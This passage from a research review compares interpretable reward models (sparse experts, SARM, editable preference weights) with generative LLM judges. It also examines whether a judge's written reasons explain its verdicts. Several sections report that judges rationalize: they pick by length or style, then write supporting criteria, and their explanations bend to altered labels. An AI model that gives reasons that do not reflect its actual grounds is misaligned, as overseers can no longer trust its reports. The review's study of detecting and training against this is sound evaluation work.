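|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score model | 70.7 | 83.5 | – | – |
| Ordinary experts | 72.9 | 84.8 | 0.996 | 0.59 |
| Sparse experts | 70.2 | 83.8 | 0.157 | 0.01 |

Evenness is 0 if one expert gets all the weight and 1 if every expert gets the same. The ordinary model therefore weighted its experts almost equally on every prompt, so the weights could not be used to explain individual decisions. Making the experts sparse and distinct lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences, and by 1.0 point on the larger Preference-700K dataset. The resulting model was about as accurate as a single-score model.

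In return, the experts became easier to identify. On SHP, 85% of an expert's top prompts came from a single category, such as cooking or professional advice (including law), compared with 61% for ordinary experts. For a question about crushing garlic, the cooking expert got 88% of the weight. The accuracy loss came mostly from broad categories, where the best expert for a prompt often didn't get the most weight.

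In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced SARM, a different design that they claim avoids this drawback altogether. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. The largest version of SARM has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights learned from preference pairs, so each active feature's contribution to the reward can be calculated exactly.

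GPT-4o names the features by reading texts that activate them. One feature, named for harmful actions and advice, has a negative weight, as it should. Another, named for ethical considerations, also responds to a stock closing line that offers further help. *Beyond Routing Weights* tested how well such descriptions matched the features' activity and found a correlation of only 0.06 on Preference-700K and 0.16 on Reddit.

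The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a single-score Skywork-Reward model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Zhang, Shi and colleagues therefore concluded that interpretability did not reduce quality. But when *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* trained SARM on Preference-700K, SARM scored 75.7 and the single-score model scored 83.5. Some of that gap may exist because the single-score model started from an existing reward model, but the claim that SARM is no less accurate is doubtful.

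In one test, adjusting SARM's weight on a safety feature had the expected effect. It raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and hardly affected other scores. The test didn't measure whether the rankings improved.

### Sparse experts with 50 labels

Distinct experts are also easier to adapt. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* took models trained on general preferences and adapted them to seven qualities, including humour, creativity and scientific rigour, with 50 labelled examples. Only the weight given to each expert changed.

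| | Accuracy after adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | 72.1 | +25.8 |
| SARM | 64.1 | +15.3 |
| Ordinary experts | 53.5 | +9.6 |
| HyRe, 20 models | 49.5 | +6.0 |
| ArmoRM | 42.9 | +0.6 |

With only five examples, sparse experts gained about 14 points. The gains were largest where the unadapted model had favoured the wrong answers, as it often did for humour. For the simulated users in Personal-LLM, sparse experts gained only 2.5 points, though ordinary experts lost 0.7.

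ArmoRM's poor result after its weights were refitted may be partly due to the update rule, which shifts weight towards heads that fit the labels but can't make any weight negative. ArmoRM picked the right answer for humour only 14% of the time, both before and after adaptation, so reversing its choices would have been right 86% of the time. Logistic regression could exploit that by fitting negative weights. ArmoRM's accuracy didn't change on five of the seven qualities, which suggests that the weights hardly moved. Its scores are so close together that the rule may have barely distinguished between the heads.

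### Weights as sentences people can edit

If choices can't settle the weights, the person who made them may be able to help. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably cares about small classes and not about alphabetical order, but a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible. Their method, from July 2026, turns the model's guesses into sentences that people can correct:

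- A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
- It condenses the reasons into a short list of named qualities, such as emotional depth for films.
- It compares options on each quality, and a regression learns to predict the results from a numerical representation of each option's text.
- After each choice, the program shows three sentences about what the person seems to like. In one version, people confirm or remove each sentence. In another, they pick a level from "prefer to skip" to "love".

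The edits provide a target value tₖ for each weight wₖ, and the program finds the weights that minimize

Bradley–Terry loss + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + wₖ²) + (μ/2)[(w₁ − t₁)² + … + (wₖ − tₖ)²]

A larger μ gives the edits more influence, and λ keeps the weights small.

In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the model had ten named qualities. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first row compares the named qualities with ten random combinations of the same text features, and the other rows show what the edits added to the named qualities.

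| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named qualities, no edits | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirm or remove sentences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choose a level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named qualities also predicted choices at least as well as the ten directions that captured the most variation between options, so using readable qualities did not appear to reduce accuracy. The edits helped most after only a few choices. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues chose λ and μ for these results afterwards, by cross-validation, because the live version had given the edits too much influence. Someone using the method on a new kind of choice would need a small pilot study to set them.

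People preferred the summaries based on their edits in every condition, even in the film experiment in which they confirmed or removed sentences, where the edits didn't improve accuracy. A person can therefore prefer an explanation that predicts their choices no better.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also generated 15 qualities for chatbot answers, including conciseness and clarity, but didn't test them with people. Those qualities captured 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and they overlapped more. Editing may therefore work less well for chatbot answers. But a program could use five weights for HelpSteer2's objectives to tell someone that they seem to prefer shorter answers and ask whether that is right.

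## How well do a generative judge's reasons explain its verdict?

A generative judge gives reasons for its verdict in ordinary sentences, so a reader doesn't have to work out what a weight or a head stands for. The reasons can also refer to details of the particular answer. Anyone can look up a claim like "Answer B gives the wrong year for the treaty", whereas a low correctness score doesn't show where the mistake is. The reasons can include faults that no fixed list of objectives covers.

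Unlike the contributions in a weighted sum, a generative judge's reasons don't have to determine its verdict. The judge generates both as text, and it may pick response B because B is longer but write that B is more accurate. Even if B is more accurate, that may have had no effect on the verdict.

### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares this task with mathematics, where language models hardly ever reached a correct answer through invalid steps because there are too many possible answers to guess the right one. When the models compared two answers, they often picked the right one but gave a critique that didn't match the human annotator's.

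Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this mismatch. They used GPT-5 to split the reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators had written for their preferences into separate points. Each judge listed its five main reasons before giving a verdict. Another language model then matched these reasons to the annotator's points, using each reason only once. A judge's score is the share of the annotator's points that its reasons matched.

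The best of 19 language models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower. In one example, the prompt was for ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, and both models correctly picked answer B. o3's reasons included that answer A's ads were too long and left out the product's name. o3-mini's reasons included B's emoji and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, but none of the annotator's four points.

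A judge may give good reasons that the annotator didn't mention, and two people might explain the same choice differently, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong. The score also doesn't measure whether the verdict depended on the reasons.

Changing the judge's input gives more direct evidence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges evaluated summaries with altered metadata labels. Their explanations often fitted the label they saw. A more structured prompt was one of two remedies that reduced the problem, but the results have no confidence intervals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

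### Agreeing on the differences but not the winner

A judge's reasons can be accurate without showing how much each one counted toward the verdict. *JudgeProfile* gives an example with two answers to a request for a home workout. All 19 judges found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reading found answer A more insightful, but eight judges picked A and eleven picked B. A judge from either group could truthfully write that A is more insightful and B more specific, which wouldn't tell a reader which answer it would choose.

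The researchers looked for this pattern across 50,013 pairs of answers, using each judge's overall verdicts and its comparisons on the 87 objectives. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the objective comparisons when they picked the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they picked different winners. These figures exclude two small judges that chose the answer shown second about 80% of the time.

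The high average hides much weaker agreement on some of the most important objectives. With all 21 judges included, these are the agreement rates for judges that picked different winners:

| Objective | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 91.5% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% |

Two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. A judge can easily see which answer is longer, but may need to know the subject to see which is more accurate. When a judge gives factual accuracy as its reason, another judge may well disagree about the facts.

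The 85.9% also covers only comparisons in which both judges gave a clear reading that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Only 22% of comparisons in which the judges picked different winners met this condition. With a single reading from each judge, agreement fell to 69.5%. In another check that used single readings, judges agreed on objectives no more often than on winners (76.5% and 76.7%). So the finding applies only to differences that are clear to both judges.

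The researchers then selected cases where two judges had clear readings on at least 20 of the same objectives and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one objective. The 14.5% falls to about 12% without the two small judges. Requiring 40 shared objectives instead of 20 lowers it to 7.5%, though this also changes which pairs of answers are in the sample.

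The remaining disagreement may come from objectives on which one of the judges gave no clear reading, or from different views of how large a difference was. The researchers also asked for each overall verdict with the answers in only one order, so some verdicts may reflect the answers' positions.

Different priorities are another explanation. The researchers estimated each judge's priorities by fitting weights that predict its verdicts from its comparisons on each objective. They refitted the weights on separate halves of the data to check their stability, and reliability ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 is perfect. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. If all the judges had shared the same priorities, estimation error would have lowered that correlation only to about 0.94.

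Some of the differences are easy to interpret. When the researchers used the same objective comparisons for every judge, Gemma-4-31B's verdicts put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, and Gemma-3-27B's put more weight on empathy than on correctness. A user might want to know this before choosing a judge, but would find it hard to learn from a few explanations.

The fitted weights predict about 82% of a judge's verdicts. The researchers caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. A judge may combine qualities in a way that a weighted sum can't capture, for example by counting detail only when both answers are correct.

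Priorities may not be the main source of disagreement. Replacing a judge's fitted weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, while replacing its comparisons on each objective lowered it to 73.9%. The two replacements aren't equally large changes, so these results can't show which source matters more, but they are a reason not to attribute all the disagreement to priorities.

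People show a similar pattern. Seven human raters agreed on the winner in 57.6% of comparisons and on individual objectives in 92.8%. The researchers had picked the 21 cases because language models disagreed about them, and asked about only two or three objectives in each, so the percentages don't describe ordinary cases.

### Rewarding the reasons in training

Judges usually learn from labels that show only which answer won. In the STEP-GRM paper, Chen and colleagues argue that this encourages rationalization, where a judge learns to pick the winner by its length or style and then writes criteria that support the choice. The judge gets the full reward whether or not its criteria led to the verdict, so asking it to write out its evaluation is not enough to make the reasons explain the verdict.

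STEP-GRM therefore also rewards the judge's verdicts on individual criteria, each of which can favour A, favour B or be neutral. A second model, called the probe, assesses the same two answers on one criterion at a time. The probe can't see the other criteria or the judge's final choice, so that choice can't influence its assessment. The judge earns one reward for picking the right winner and another based on the share of its criterion verdicts that match the probe's.

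Suppose the judge correctly picks A and marks all four of its criteria as favouring A. According to the probe, two favour A, one favours B and one is neutral. The judge gets 1 for the winner but 0.5 for the criteria. If training had rewarded only picking the correct winner, the judge would not have been penalised for marking every criterion as favouring A.

The probe doesn't check whether the criteria are worth using. To address this, Chen and colleagues have the judge reread its own text with a reference rubric added to the input. Training then reinforces the wording that the rubric makes more likely. After training, the judge works without the rubric or the probe.

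The training data came from about 109,000 preference pairs, each with an evaluation written by a much larger language model. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 of them as worked examples for the judge, 10,000 to train the probe and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. They then tested the judge on HelpSteer3 pairs outside the training set, using human feedback as the reference:

| Training | Correct winner | Criteria match human reasons | Correct verdicts on matched criteria |
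|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the winner only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the right winner made its verdicts more accurate but its reasons worse. The reference rubric mainly improved the choice of criteria, and the probe mainly improved the verdicts on them. But even the full method gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the matched criteria, so a reader shouldn't accept its rubric without checking each line.

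RightDiff applies a similar idea to the differences between two answers. A factual error counts as material, while length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. Chen and colleagues produced the worked examples in separate steps. A large language model first listed the differences, quoting both answers. It then wrote the rubric from only the prompt and this list, which made it harder to invent criteria for a choice it had already made. Chen and colleagues discarded examples with the wrong winner or with quotations that didn't appear in the answers.

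During reinforcement learning, another model compares the judge's claims with a list of reference evidence. The reward is

R = (1 if the winner is right, otherwise 0) × (total match score / number of reference points)

Suppose the list has four points and the judge makes six claims. Only the first four claims count, so the judge can't raise its score by adding more. If two of those four match fully and one matches halfway, the reward is 2.5/4, or 0.625. The reward would be 0 if the judge had picked the wrong winner.

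The results on HelpSteer3 follow the same pattern as STEP-GRM's:

| Training | Correct winner | Reference reasons found | Correct winner without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to use the same format | 68.2 | 42.1 | 27.6 |
| Worked examples only | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Reward for the winner only | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| RightDiff | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

The first row suggests that a judge can follow a careful-looking format without judging carefully. The prompted judge also listed differences before choosing, but it often picked the right winner without finding the evidence for it.

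Poor reasons can also make verdicts less accurate. Rewarding the judge only for picking the correct winner raised RightDiff's RewardBench score from 84.2 to 85.4 but lowered its score on RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge, from 73.5 to 71.8. The full method raised both scores. In the STEP-GRM experiments, however, rewarding only the correct pick improved both scores, so the harm to accuracy isn't consistent.

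Wang and colleagues also rewarded judges for both matching human reasons and picking the right winner. Their judge's agreement with human reasons rose from 25% to 37%. The judge beat those trained only to pick the winner by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench.

These results are good evidence that training can bring a judge's reasons closer to a reference. But RightDiff's test closely resembles the reward it was trained on, and language models prepared the reference evidence in both papers by Chen and colleagues. A better match also doesn't prove that the verdict depends on the reasons. In use, RightDiff can see both answers while it writes the rubric, so it could still choose a winner first.

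Chen and colleagues also used both judges to choose training data for another language model. The models trained on STEP-GRM's and RightDiff's choices averaged 48.8 and 48.7, compared with 42.2 for one trained on ArmoRM's choices. This comparison doesn't include a judge trained only on winners, so we can't tell whether better reasons caused the improvement.

### Convincing reasons

Readers may not notice when reasons fail to explain a verdict. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people prefer one written rationale to another. They used chatbot answers to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 questions from MT-Bench. Three language models rated the reasoning on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers rated a sample. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict people's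 preferences from each set of ratings and measured how much each quality affected the predictions.

Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth". They also rated faithfulness, meaning whether the model's actual computation or the evidence supports the reasoning. Across the eight combinations of two datasets and four sets of ratings, plausibility was among the five most influential qualities five times and faithfulness only once.

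This is understandable, because a reader can't see the model's computation. But it means that training a judge to write explanations people like could make the explanations more persuasive without making them more faithful. The study covers solutions to problems, though, and people may value different qualities in explanations of verdicts.

Asking another language model to check the reasons is also unreliable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested language models' explanations for denying requests. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for having true reasons, but the ratings barely differed between explanations that matched the real grounds for the decision and those that didn't.

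Some judges did better when asked more specifically whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation. The researchers calculated that GPT-6 Luna would then rate a valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%, where guessing gives 50%. They could tell which judges to trust by comparing the ratings with an exact check, but no such check exists for whether one email is more pleasant than another.

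### What a reviewer can check and change

A reviewer can check a quotation or a date in a generative judge's reasons, but can't calculate whether those reasons lead to the verdict. That link is the hard part to review, whereas with a multi-objective model the hard part is checking what each head measures.

A reviewer can test whether a judge's reasons explain its verdict by correcting the fault the judge named and running the judge again. If the judge rejected response B for giving the wrong year, for example, the reviewer can put the right year in B. B may still lose because of other faults, so a single test proves little. A more informative test covers a few dozen verdicts and, in separate runs, corrects faults of similar size that the judge didn't mention. If correcting the named faults changes the winner no more often than correcting the unmentioned ones, the reasons explain the verdicts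 poorly.

With an open model, a reviewer can also edit the reasons, for example by reversing the judge's verdict on every criterion, and then let the judge generate its final choice. If the judge still picks the same winner, the choice probably didn't depend on the written reasons.

A judge may not apply a new instruction as intended. When *JudgeProfile* gave four judges a rubric of six important criteria, the accuracy of predicting their verdicts from their original objective comparisons fell by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The rubric made Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts more accurate, but it also moved the judge's fitted weights further from the ones that best matched the labels.

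Changing a combining weight has a more predictable effect than changing a judge's instructions. The reviewer can recalculate every earlier decision from the saved scores and list the ones that would change, without running the model again. To see the effect of a new instruction, the reviewer has to rerun the judge on every pair.

*JudgeProfile* combines the two approaches by reweighting a judge's separate comparisons. The weighted sum determines the winner, so the judge has no overall verdict to justify after the fact. If the judge also writes a reason for each comparison, a reviewer can check the reasons against the answers and change the weights directly. The judge may still favour one answer in every comparison because of that answer's style.
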